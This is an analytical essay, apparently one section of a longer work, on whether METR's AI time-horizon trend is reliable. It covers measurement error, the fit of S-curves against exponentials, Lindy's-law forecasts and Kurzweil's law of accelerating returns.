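Forecasts based on the old rate soon looked too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, a METR researcher recalled that a little less than two doublings a year, starting from about five hours for Opus 4.5, implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours. That is about 1.3 doublings, well over half of the year's expected growth, in the first few weeks of the year.

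A rule that the time horizon doubles every seven months predicts a particular value for each date, so a reading far above that value is as much of a miss as one far below. People rarely call a trend refuted when the readings come in above the line, however. The weaker claim that the horizon at least doubles every seven months has survived. Anyone who would count every faster reading as a success is making this weaker claim and should say so, because only slower growth can refute it.

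The newer rate may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, put growth at ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute spending. The November figure is still about ten times a year, so the predicted slowdown has not yet appeared, but it could still come by the end of 2027.

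### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Most of the doubt about the time horizon concerns how many hours a particular model gets. METR says its error ranges have usually covered about a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.5, the 95 percent range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR researcher who compiled the list of limitations didn't know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

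The ranges widen when a model can do nearly every task in the test. Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to estimate where its ability ended. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks.

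METR's choices about human testers matter as well:

- Averaging successful times in the ordinary way would make tasks about 25 percent longer.
- Treating a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes longer still would also lengthen them.
- When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code.

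A system's horizon in hours depends a great deal on which people's completion times are used to measure it, and also on the kind of work. The horizon for visual tasks on a computer is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and METR's list puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

None of this necessarily affects the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every point on the logarithmic chart would be one doubling too high, and the line through them would have the same slope. METR therefore treats the slope as its main result. The slope is about the same whether GPT-2, the 2019 model at the start of the chart, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. METR also found that adding random errors to the human times barely changed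 its results.

Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend line. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. If experts systematically overestimate how long those tasks take, only recent models get inflated horizons, and progress appears to speed up when it hasn't.

By a rough calculation, experts would have to overstate the length of the newest tasks about 6.5-fold, relative to the older ones, for this error to explain the whole speed-up. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubled about 5.6 times in the 20 months between the first paper and the November update. At one every seven months, it would have doubled about 2.9 times. If experts overstated the length by a factor of two, the true doubling time would be about 4.4 months. Mistaken estimates could plausibly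 explain part of the speed-up, but probably not all of it.

Nathan Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that METR had timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. The objection to the sample mainly concerns the height of the trend line, because a faster or slower group would shift the whole line without changing its slope, unless the group differed from other people more on long tasks than on short ones.

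The choice of tasks could affect the slope of the trend. METR's tasks rarely involve working with others, using a limited resource carefully or risking mistakes with serious consequences, and a computer has to be able to score the result. Kwa and colleagues checked for this problem by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. The researchers conceded that the trend could still be meaningfully slower on the tasks in a software engineer's job, since their experiments could detect only large differences.

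METR also lists as a limitation that developers can train models on any task a computer can score. Such training would make the trend line steeper than progress on work that is hard to score, and adding more automatically scored tasks would not reveal the difference.

The choice of 50 percent has drawn criticism too. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argued that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI and that a chart based on 50 percent success doesn't address it. Opus 4.5, for example, had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had recorded, but its 80 percent horizon was about the same as that of older models. Still, METR has found similar trends at both levels, with the 80 percent horizon roughly five times shorter in the first paper. The two results are not fully independent, because METR reads both from the same two-parameter curve. If a model improves on very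 long tasks, the curve can flatten and its 80 percent horizon can fall, even though the model got no worse at any task.

Nobody has measured the time-horizon trend at 99 percent reliability. METR estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

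### Equal multiples and equal steps

A time horizon has a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. This doesn't show that the system with the longer horizon is twice as able, or even that each doubling of the horizon is an equal gain in ability. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises by the same amount whenever the time a human needs to complete it doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

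They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data, which could rise at any speed but never fall. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

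To check that the flexible curve was an improvement, they fitted it to some families of tasks and used it to predict success on the others. On all 12 measures they used, its predictions were better than those from a version of METR's method with the same β for every system. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, whose estimates changed the most.

The new curve doesn't overturn the trend. The calculation doesn't use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizons have grown exponentially. Their method also gives each system an ability score, the α of METR's formula. When rescaled to match the chart, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizon estimates were. METR may therefore have been plotting ability on its tasks, with hours as labels. This makes the flat stretch a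 less likely explanation for why progress seemed to speed up after 2023, since the ability scores follow METR's line without being converted into minutes.

Under the formula, if every system has the same β, a system's horizon is 2^(α/β). Whenever α rises by β, the horizon doubles and the system's odds of success on any given task rise by a fixed factor, about 1.5 for a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.5. An exponential rise in the horizon is therefore a steady rise in α expressed in different units.

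Lewis reaches a similar conclusion and argues that the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by capability. METR's revised estimate for Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes added by Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5, which few people would say is true. On a logarithmic scale, the step is about 1.3 doublings, after roughly 13 since GPT-2. This comparison is a good reason to reject the proportional reading but a weaker reason to accept the logarithmic one, since many other scales would also shrink the last step, and Lewis himself doubts that any existing scale is right.

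Tadepalli, who equates capability with the share of research tasks that AI can do, has to convert the horizon into that share, which requires knowing how many tasks there are of each length. If 20 percent of tasks take longer than a system's horizon, and that share halves whenever the horizon doubles, two doublings would raise the share AI can do from 80 percent to 90 and then to 95. If there were more very long tasks, the same two doublings would raise it less. METR's chart does not show how task lengths are distributed, so Tadepalli has to assume a distribution.

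METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. Even if an AI system needed human help half as often, its failures would probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extended the 80 percent horizon at one doubling every seven months and concluded that AI would be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". But the 5,000-fold growth on that trend is in the length of the tasks. GPT-4's 50 percent horizon is about four minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. An AI system that could complete a two-month software project half the time would be extraordinary, but calling it "5000 times more capable" is no more accurate than calling it "12 doublings more capable".

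The number is also very sensitive to the growth rate. One doubling every seven months gives 5,000-fold growth in a little over seven years, while METR's rate of one every 131 days gives roughly million-fold growth over the same period. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but even if it did, the multiple would measure task length.

### Judgment and work inside AI companies

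METR's November update tried to deal with two of these problems. It added tasks that experts think would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

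These findings are consistent with the explanation that developers progress fastest where computers can check the answers. They don't show that progress on judgment is slow, since that would require results from several generations of models on the same tests. So far, researchers have measured a steep trend on work that a computer can score, but have only initial results for some of the rest.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares the curve with data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how their own staff use AI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that took people about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment Naam made for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as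 long as OpenAI's.

Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself. The benchmark figures are scores on a capabilities index converted into hours, not direct measurements by METR. The human times may not be comparable either. Naam notes that an expert may do a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. A tenfold difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold if the companies counted their own experts' time. The remaining shortfall would still be real, and it is plausible because an engineer's daily work is messier than METR's tests.

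A constant gap would affect the level of the trend line more than its growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months the models would close it in about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated curves. If that continued, the benchmark trend would not describe real work even after correcting for the current gap. But four months is little more than one doubling at METR's latest rate, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. Staff also choose which jobs to give the models, and if they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the success rate at each length can stay flat while ability rises.

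METR's position is closer to Naam's than the title of his essay suggests. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. METR and Naam disagree about whether the trend has the same slope for real work as for METR's tasks. A few years of company data, collected the same way throughout, could settle that.

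### Side by side with transistor counts

| | Transistor count | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What doubles | Switches on a chip | Human time for tasks that a system completes half the time |
| Source of the number | A count | A curve fitted to test results |
| Error in one reading | Small, once people agree on what counts as a chip | About a factor of two each way, and more for the best models |
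| Upper limit of the instrument | None | About 16 hours with METR's 228 tasks |
| Doubling time | One year, later about two | About seven months, later under four |
| Record | About 27 doublings since Intel's first processor in 1971 | About 14 to 17 doublings between GPT-2 in 2019 and a 16-hour horizon in 2026 |

The time-horizon trend is stronger than its critics allow in that it spans fourteen doublings, a much longer record than the five data points Moore had in 1965. Over that many doublings, a factor-of-two error in one measurement changes the trend little. Like Moore's forecast, the trend has a unit with a true zero and a rate that anyone can check.

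The biggest difference between the two measures is that engineers can count a trillion transistors the same way as a thousand, while METR has to write new tasks whenever models outgrow the old ones, and the new tasks may not continue the old scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty to hold beyond about 30 hours, where METR's timed tasks end. The relationship could flatten again, so that horizons leap ahead with little gain in ability, or steepen, so that they seem to stall.

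Moore also understood the causes of his curve well enough to forecast in 1975 that it would slow. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons to better reasoning, better use of tools and greater reliability, but they don't quantify these causes, so readers can't use them to predict when the doubling should slow.

Companies have also come to treat both curves as targets. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher time-horizon scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope of keeping those scores rising. Chip makers could keep up with Moore's law only by putting more transistors on a chip, but AI developers can lengthen a time horizon by training on the kinds of task METR uses, and some of that gain may not carry over to work that can't be scored automatically.

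## Telling exponential growth from an S-curve

METR's record of fourteen or more doublings fits an exponential well, but the early part of an S-curve would fit it about as well. The two curves are almost identical until the quantity gets fairly close to its ceiling, so people who expect AI progress to level off and people who expect it to continue can both accept METR's chart.

### How late the difference appears

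The standard S-curve has a ceiling K, an early growth rate r and an inflection point t₀:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before the inflection point, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term. Dropping it leaves the pure exponential that the S-curve follows at first:

E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the S-curve by the exponential gives

N / E = 1 − N / K

When a quantity on the S-curve has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, it is 10 percent below the pure exponential, and the same rule holds for any other percentage. The gap does not reach a factor of two until the inflection point, at 50 percent. The percentage growth rate falls in the same proportion, so the doubling time gets longer. The table shows this for a quantity that at first doubles every seven months.

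| Fraction of ceiling reached | Reading as a share of the exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 75% | 9.3 months |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 14 months |
| 90% | 10% | 70 months |

An S-curve takes a little over three of its early doubling times, or 22 months in this example, to climb from 10 percent of its ceiling to its inflection point at 50 percent. A quantity can therefore be less than two years from its inflection point and still be within 10 percent of the exponential.

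METR's estimate for a single model can be off by about a factor of two in either direction, so one estimate could reveal an S-curve only around its inflection point. If 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth and their errors are independent, about six would be enough to detect an S-curve that has reached a quarter of its ceiling. Detecting one at a tenth of its ceiling would take more than forty. By January 2026 METR had published estimates for 33 models, spread over seven years.

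This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because the models' horizon estimates share some errors, and an error that moves every point by the same factor can't create or hide a bend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

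The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes we know the true exponential. In practice a forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same readings, so the fitted line tilts toward the later ones and hides part of the shortfall. Some measurement errors could also look like a bend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, their quick times would make the hardest tasks look too short, and the newest models' measured horizons would be too low.

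Finding the ceiling is harder still. Rearranging the formula gives

K = N × E / (E − N)

Suppose that exponential growth would have brought the time horizon to 10 hours by now. If METR measures 9 hours, a logistic S-curve with the same early growth would level off at 90 hours. If it measures 9.5 hours, the ceiling is 190 hours, and at 9.9 hours it is 990. A measurement of 10.1 hours implies no ceiling. An error of a few percent, far smaller than METR's measurement error, can therefore multiply the implied ceiling several times over or remove it.

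METR says it did not fit an S-curve partly because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the problem to the damping term, the part of the growth equation that slows the curve down. Growth at any moment is rN − (r/K)N², where N is the current level, r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. When N is 1 percent of K, the second term, which is the damping, is a hundredth the size of the first, so early readings provide a good estimate of r but almost no information about K.

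METR also says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. This is evidence against a ceiling close to current measurements, but much weaker evidence against one ten times higher, because a curve at a tenth of its ceiling would show hardly any slowing.

### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data already showed an inflection point. Kwa and colleagues had considered an S-curve in their original paper but set it aside because its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to updated data on the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

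Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these errors are about 5 and 18 minutes, which is how far each curve typically missed a model's horizon. These are in-sample errors, meaning the researchers scored each curve on the data they had used to fit it.

The choice of units explains much of the difference. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon in minutes. If a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at eight minutes instead of four, the squared error is 16. If it misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by only 10 percent, the squared error is about 260. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would count about fifty times as much as the other.

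A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. In 2025 the best horizons were 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4, 137 for GPT-5 and 162 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These points lie close to a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve, so the fit put the middle of the curve in 2025.

The logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's errors grow in proportion to the horizon. GPT-5's measured horizon of 137 minutes could easily have been 70 or 270. A curve with three adjustable parameters that typically passes within five minutes of these measurements is probably fitting some of their errors as well as the trend. The errors should be measured on a logarithmic scale even if the fit leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could be justified on the grounds that the last few models matter most for predicting the next one and that the older models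 have little to do with the methods developers use now.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts. Base ability comes from pretraining and from later training that doesn't teach reasoning. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through problems step by step. The two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. If base ability alone gives a model a horizon of 10 minutes and reasoning multiplies it by four, the horizon is 40 minutes. The horizon can keep rising after base ability stops improving, as long as reasoning improves.

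Fitting a separate S-curve to each part puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. The researchers also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves) for both parts.

| Curve | What the researchers fitted it to | Mean squared error, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
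| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Two parts, S-curves | Success or failure on each task | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two parts, splines | Success or failure on each task | 512 |
| Two parts, exponentials | Success or failure on each task | 2,875 |

The last row shows that the errors in the table reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when reasoning contributes nothing, so it should fit about as well as METR's line or better if both were fitted to the same target. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to results on individual tasks and then scored it in minutes. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

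They also proved a theorem about the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve, with inflection points at regular intervals. While all k technologies are in their early phase, the product's growth rate is k times that of any one of them. Each technology stops contributing once it passes its inflection point, so the growth rate falls in steps to zero, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends downward throughout. METR's line has instead bent upward, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to under four, so the theorem's simplified model doesn't describe that record. The fitted two-part model can, however, show growth speeding up when reasoning arrives and slowing down later.

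Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the existing exponential forecasts were, and said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the same aim in its abstract and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. But its full title changes the original question into a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

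### What later models scored

The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, so its date, 6 June 2025, can be used to estimate the ceiling. That date falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, whose horizons *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. Half the ceiling is therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is about 3 hours 20 minutes.

| Model | Horizon measured by METR | Share of a 200-minute ceiling | Among the 15 models fitted? |
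|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 55% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 69% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 81% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 145% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 360% | No |

METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from early January, used the model's estimate as its example of what a time horizon means. That estimate was already above the curve's implied ceiling, but it didn't refute the curve, because METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

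Opus 4.6 refuted it. METR added the model on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. Even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, is well over 200 minutes. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but the change moved Opus 4.5 by only four minutes, far too little to explain the result.

Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, the seven-month exponential gives a little over two and a half hours for the date Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so both curves were too low by a factor of about four. METR's newer rate, a doubling every 131 days, gives about seven hours starting from Opus 4.5, which is within the range for Opus 4.6. METR had published that rate eleven days before the date on the preprint.

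So the result contradicted one particular exponential and one particular S-curve. Supporters of exponentials could adopt a shorter doubling time, and supporters of S-curves a higher ceiling, but either change makes a new forecast that has to be tested against later readings.

The two-part model also predicted that reasoning gains would start to slow in the middle of 2026 and the horizon would level off. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, so growth had not levelled off by then. The forecast was also too low, since it stayed close to METR's exponential until July and that exponential was far too low by February. A slowdown that began in the summer could still be too small to see, as the S-curve formula implies.

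Ge and colleagues forecast that progress will plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs, and this condition makes the forecast hard to test. If growth continues, a defender can say that a breakthrough must have occurred, with the growth itself as the only evidence. To prevent this, the forecast would need a definition of "breakthrough" that doesn't depend on the time horizon, such as a new stage of training that most leading developers adopt.

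The claim that exponential forecasts are fragile held up best. A forecast made in early 2025 with the standard doubling time was off by a factor of four within a year, in the opposite direction from the error the researchers were warning about.

Comparing forecasts on later data is the right remedy, and Epoch AI did this in its test for acceleration. But the test did not compare exponentials with S-curves, because none of its eight curves was an S-curve. Six could only speed up or stay straight. The other two allowed breaks between straight lines, so they could slow down but not level off smoothly.

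### Bends that forecasters called too early

Scott Alexander replied to the S-curve argument in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to the assumption that it will do so around the time of the analysis. He gives three cases in which forecasters made that mistake, and ranks the Pennsylvania paper as the worst.

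Birth rates are another case. In several countries they have fallen steadily, and United Nations forecasters have repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to slow. Alexander notes that it may have ended in South Korea in the past year, while it continues in Colombia and Chile. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so anyone can calculate the latest date by which a steady decline must end. Even with this known limit, the forecasters could not tell when the decline would slow.

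The other case is solar power. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra compares actual installations with successive forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Installations kept growing even though the forecasts showed them levelling off. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on given policies, not as predictions, which excuses some of the error. But readers used them as forecasts, and the errors were all in the same direction.

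These cases show people declaring too early that a trend is flattening, but they don't show how common the mistake is, because Alexander chose them as examples of it. Someone could just as easily list trends that people extended too far, such as Koomey's law of energy efficiency, which was already out of date when he published it. To learn which mistake is more common, we would have to collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then count each kind of mistake.

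Alexander's more important argument is that the best way to predict a bend is to understand the process that produces the trend. In an epidemic, for example, forecasters need to know how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many people can still catch it. If each patient at first infects three others, the number of people who are ill stops rising once two thirds of the population are immune, because each patient then infects only one other on average. Forecasters can calculate this point while cases are still growing exponentially, because they have measured the spread and the population separately from the curve.

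Moore's 1975 forecast also rested on the causes of past growth. He could not have predicted from the shape of his curve up to then that the doubling was about to slow.

For AI, forecasters understand some parts of the process, such as how much data centres cost and how long they take to build. Alexander says they are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and that nobody knows why scaling laws work or whether they might stop. He concludes that anyone who says the trend will never reach some dangerous level must either offer a model of the process and explain where the existing models go wrong, or admit that they have no model and accept a neutral default.

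It is reasonable to ask for a model or a default from someone who says AI won't reach the dangerous level by a certain date, but someone who says it will needs one just as much. As Popper argued, extending a trend requires a reason to think its causes will continue.

Alexander's point about levels is stronger than his point about timing, and the formula shows why. An S-curve reaches a level L later than the exponential by

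log₂(1 / (1 − L/K)) doubling times

A month of human work is about 167 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete initially doubles every seven months, an S-curve with a ceiling of ten times that level would reach month-long tasks about one month later than an exponential would. The delay is seven months if the ceiling is twice the level and about two years if it is 10 percent above it. If the ceiling is below the level, the S-curve never gets there. Predicting an S-curve is therefore little reassurance without a reason to think the ceiling is low, and early data can't provide one.

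### Lindy's law as a default

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for someone who knows nothing about the process. Under this law, a trend will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives the example of a visitor reading a sign that tells when a geyser last erupted. If it erupted 10 minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is likely. If it erupted 100,000 years ago, one that soon is extremely unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive at almost exactly the end of the wait.

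Assume that we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent. If the trend is a years old, the probability that it will end within the next s years is

P = s / (a + s)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. If it ends within two years of then, it will have lasted less than nine years, and at least seven ninths of its life had already passed. The probability of this is two ninths, or the 22 percent he gives.

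The phrase "on average" has two reasonable readings. Under this formula, seven more years is the median, so the trend is as likely to end before then as after. The mean is infinite, because the formula gives very long lives too much probability for the mean to be finite. In another version of the law, seven more years is the mean. That version squares the probability that the trend survives two more years, which falls from 78 percent to 60. The chance that the trend ends within two years therefore nearly doubles, from 22 percent to about 40.

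The start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet wins the image-recognition contest | 14 years | 13% |
| 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model | 8 years | 20% |
| 2019, GPT-2 and the start of METR's chart | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024, the change of slope in Epoch AI's index | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander's own statement of the rule supports the last row, although he says that most people choose 2019, somewhat arbitrarily. He says the median time until an unexplained trend changes shape should be the time since it last changed. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise faster in 2024, and METR's time horizon also began to grow faster around then. Two years after a change of slope, the rule gives an even chance of another within the next two years.

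A more recent break would raise the figure again. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). If the trend changed shape in October 2025, it was about a year old when METR published the assessment, and the chance of another change within two years was 67 percent. According to the commentary, the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, so the date of the last change depends on which models are counted. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

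The 22 percent is the chance that the whole run of improvement ends, while the 50 percent is the chance that the slope changes in either direction, and the latest changes have been accelerations. Quoting 50 percent as the chance of a plateau therefore misuses the rule. So does quoting 22 percent as the chance that a doubling time of 3.6 months will fail, because that doubling time is much younger than seven years.

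Lindy's law also assumes that a trend does not wear out with age. A book that has been in print for fifty years may well last another fifty, but a person of a hundred will not live to two hundred. AI progress may be more like the person, because part of it depends on spending that can't grow indefinitely. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, seven more years would raise the cost of a $500 million training run about 6,400-fold, to $3.2 trillion. Better methods could replace some of this spending, but Lindy's law doesn't account for the limit on it. Alexander offers the law only for conditions of true ignorance, so it doesn't apply once we know what a training run costs.

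The assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People usually ask how long a trend will last only once it has become impressive, which for AI was several years after it began. That may be later in the trend's life than a random moment would be. The bias could also run the other way if people keep asking for decades.

Lindy's law applies only to a trend that is still running, and the S-curve formula shows that this can be hard to establish. In 2010 the doubling of computing's energy efficiency appeared to be about sixty years old. The law would have given it a 3 percent chance of ending within two years, but the old rate had already ended around 2000.

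## Treating a plateau as a pause

When a quantity stops growing, someone who expected more growth can give up the trend claim or call the plateau a pause. The bare statement that growth will resume can't be proved wrong, because it has no deadline. But people who make it usually have an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Growth has continued through several different technologies.
2. Whenever growth stalled, a new technology arrived and restarted it.
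3. Whatever produced those technologies is still working.
4. The present stall is therefore temporary.

The first two premises are about history, so anyone can check them. The third is about the present, and people often support it only with the first two. According to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, the investor Paul Graham was struck that AI insiders think they need several new discoveries to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expect to make them because of the past rate of discovery. This argument extends another trend, the rate of discovery, so, as Popper argued, it needs a reason to think that the conditions behind the past rate still hold.

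### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its fullest form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He held that technology is an evolutionary process in which people use the tools from one stage to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. He called each approach to a problem, such as shrinking transistors to make computers faster, a paradigm. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve. When one nears its limit, another takes over, and the series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.

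Kurzweil accepted that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until food and space run out. But he thought technology draws on resources with no foreseeable limit, namely better tools at each stage and human ingenuity responding to changing markets. He expected the physical limits of matter and energy to become an issue only after 2100.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, so he counted Moore's law as the fifth paradigm. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

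This record supports the first premise better than the second. The computing curve kept rising through all four changes of technology, so it offers hardly any examples of a new technology ending a stall. Kurzweil did see growth level off and then accelerate again in his charts of communications. But if new computing technologies usually arrived before the old ones ran out, a long plateau would suggest that the pattern had broken. Four changes is also a small sample. After four successes in four trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 percent, and even that figure assumes that nobody chose the cases for their outcome.

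Kurzweil explained the exponential with two assumptions. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to computing power:

V = a × W

dW/dt = b × V

Together they give dW/dt = ab × W, so W grows in proportion to its own size, which makes its growth exponential. Kurzweil then added spending on computers, N, which he assumed was also growing exponentially, so that dW/dt = b × N × V. This makes the growth rate rise exponentially, which he called double exponential growth.

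Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in MIT Technology Review in 2011 that complex systems such as the brain get harder to understand as research advances. They called this the complexity brake. One way to add a brake to Kurzweil's equations is to make knowledge proportional to the square root of W instead of W. If both versions start at W = 1 and at first grow at a rate of 1 per unit of time, then after ten units W is about 22,000 in Kurzweil's version and 36 in the braked version. The braked version can still grow exponentially if spending does, but it slows down as soon as spending levels off.

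The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies kept hiring more researchers, though doubling seems to have become harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Allen and Greaves also pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is a summary of past rates and, unlike a law of physics, could stop holding at any time. Kurzweil replied that thermodynamics is a summary too, since nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves reliably. The comparison is weak because irregularities average out over countless molecules, but Kurzweil's history of computing has only five paradigms.

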